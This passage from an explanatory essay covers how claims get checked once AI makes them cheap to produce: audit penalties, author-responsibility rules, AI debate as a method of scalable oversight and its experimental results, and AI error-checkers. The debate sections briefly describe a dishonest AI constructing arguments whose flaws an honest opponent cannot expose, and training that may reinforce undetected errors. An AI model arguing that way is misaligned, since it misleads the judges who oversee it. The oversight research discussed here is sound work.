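If the number of claims doubles and the number of audits stays the same, the share audited falls from 10% to 5%, and the penalty has to more than double. Making audits twice as accurate would make up for this. But large penalties are risky when audits make mistakes. If audits wrongly condemn 5% of honest claims, then auditing 10% of claims with a penalty of £115,000 costs an honest producer £575 per claim on average, and some honest producers may submit nothing as a result.

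Producers who make many false claims are easier to catch. If each false claim has an 8% chance of being exposed, someone who submits 20 has an 81% chance of being caught at least once, and the checker can then re-examine all their work. This works only if producers keep the same identity, because someone who can submit each claim under a new name faces only the 8% risk each time.

Penalties suit people and firms because they have money, jobs and reputations to lose. An AI model owns nothing, so any fine has to fall on the company or person using it. Developers can penalise a model's errors during training, but only those that someone detects, so training may also reinforce undetected errors.

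STOC therefore requires all listed authors to be human and holds them responsible for their submissions. That gives authors a reason to check their own papers before submitting them, but not everyone has a reputation to lose. ICLR now allows each author to submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

Responsibility also means little if authors can't judge their own papers. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether they can with a supervised exam that software writes for each paper. In a trial with 31 researchers, the automated scores distinguished well between papers that participants had written and papers they hadn't. Passing shows that an author understands a paper well enough to assess it, though the paper could still be wrong.

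### Debates between AI systems

In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge (a person or another AI system) decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

An opponent can reduce how much a judge has to check, as in the earlier example of closing government programmes. Suppose someone claims that at least one of 1,024 sets of closures keeps the deficit under its limit in all 1,024 scenarios. Checking every set in every scenario would take about a million calculations. In a debate, one system names a set, the other names a scenario in which it fails, and the judge checks only that combination. The first system can win by naming a set that always works, if one exists, and otherwise the second can always find a scenario that defeats the proposal.

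Longer debates can settle claims that switch more often between "some" and "every". According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge is limited to polynomial time. PSPACE is the large class of problems that interactive proofs can verify.

Optimal play in a debate may require an impossible amount of computation, but in 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side has to do only about as much work as solving the problem takes. For example, suppose one system gives a false total for a million payments. It then has to give a total for each half, and its opponent picks a half with a false total. After 20 such rounds they disagree about a single payment, which the judge can look up. The opponent only had to add up the payments, which the judge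 never had to do.

Other arguments are harder to divide. A dishonest system may construct an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, so the honest system can't show it to the judge. In 2025 the same researchers proposed a version in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without needing to find the exact error. This version's guarantee doesn't cover arguments whose conclusion depends on tiny changes in those probabilities.

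Experiments have given mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier ones, which found judges more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI system that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In one, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), AI systems debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Software checked the systems' quotations against the stories, so the judges had some facts they didn't need to take on trust.

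*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The debates helped human judges, especially less confident ones. In one comparison of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games to study how oversight weakens as the supervised system gets stronger, measuring ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player would score about 9%, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 9–14% of the time in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

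Debate should help most with empirical claims whose flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. An opponent could have pointed to the formula that left five countries out of the debt study, and a judge with no training in economics could have confirmed the mistake by looking at the spreadsheet. An opponent could also point out that a budget score assumes temporary tax cuts will continue. The judge might not know which baseline to use, but would know that the score depends on the choice.

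The theorems assume that the judge can settle the last point in dispute. Many policy arguments end with a question that nobody can answer from the available data. In the town where 70% of programme participants and 40% of other jobseekers found work, one system could argue that the programme helped, and the other could argue that the people who enrolled were already more motivated. If nobody recorded motivation, the data don't show which is right, and the judge may choose the more persuasive system. Debate might still turn up a useful placebo test or forgotten records. But it can't create missing data or prove an untestable assumption, so judges should be able to answer "the evidence doesn't settle this" instead of having to pick a winner.

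### AI also makes checking cheaper

Checking has become much cheaper too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI verifiers on papers with known errors. The first "reasoning" models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

These improvements could make a large difference. Suppose 840 of 1,000 evaluations have one severe error each, and a verifier passes all the sound ones. If it finds 30% of the errors, 79% of the evaluations it passes have a severe error. If it finds five-sixths of them, that share falls to 47%, and if it finds 99%, to 5%.

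Real papers are harder to check. The verifiers found a smaller share of the errors in papers with more than one error, and their confidence scores weren't reliable enough to show when a person could skip the review. The 99% figure also covers only the types of error in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's classification. Someone has to check the verifiers too, and planting known errors measures only how well they find errors of that kind.

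Checks that are easy to run can also create more work for people. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI system on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460. At two hours per flagged article, one person would need nearly four years to assess them. Many flags may be trivial or wrong. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared list of 872 "major errors" that an AI model reported in astrophysics papers. Many were the AI's own mistakes, and experts had to spend time showing this.

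Experts could identify those mistakes quickly because they knew the papers. In Cowen's excerpt, Alexis Akira Toda similarly found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in economic theory but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find it.

The balance between producing and checking claims is most likely to improve for claims that can be tested with existing data and code, or with a formal proof. Mathematicians can already find some errors quickly. OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts less than a day after posting 722 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Checking whether a training scheme raises earnings after five years could still take five years, however easily an AI system can write the evaluation.
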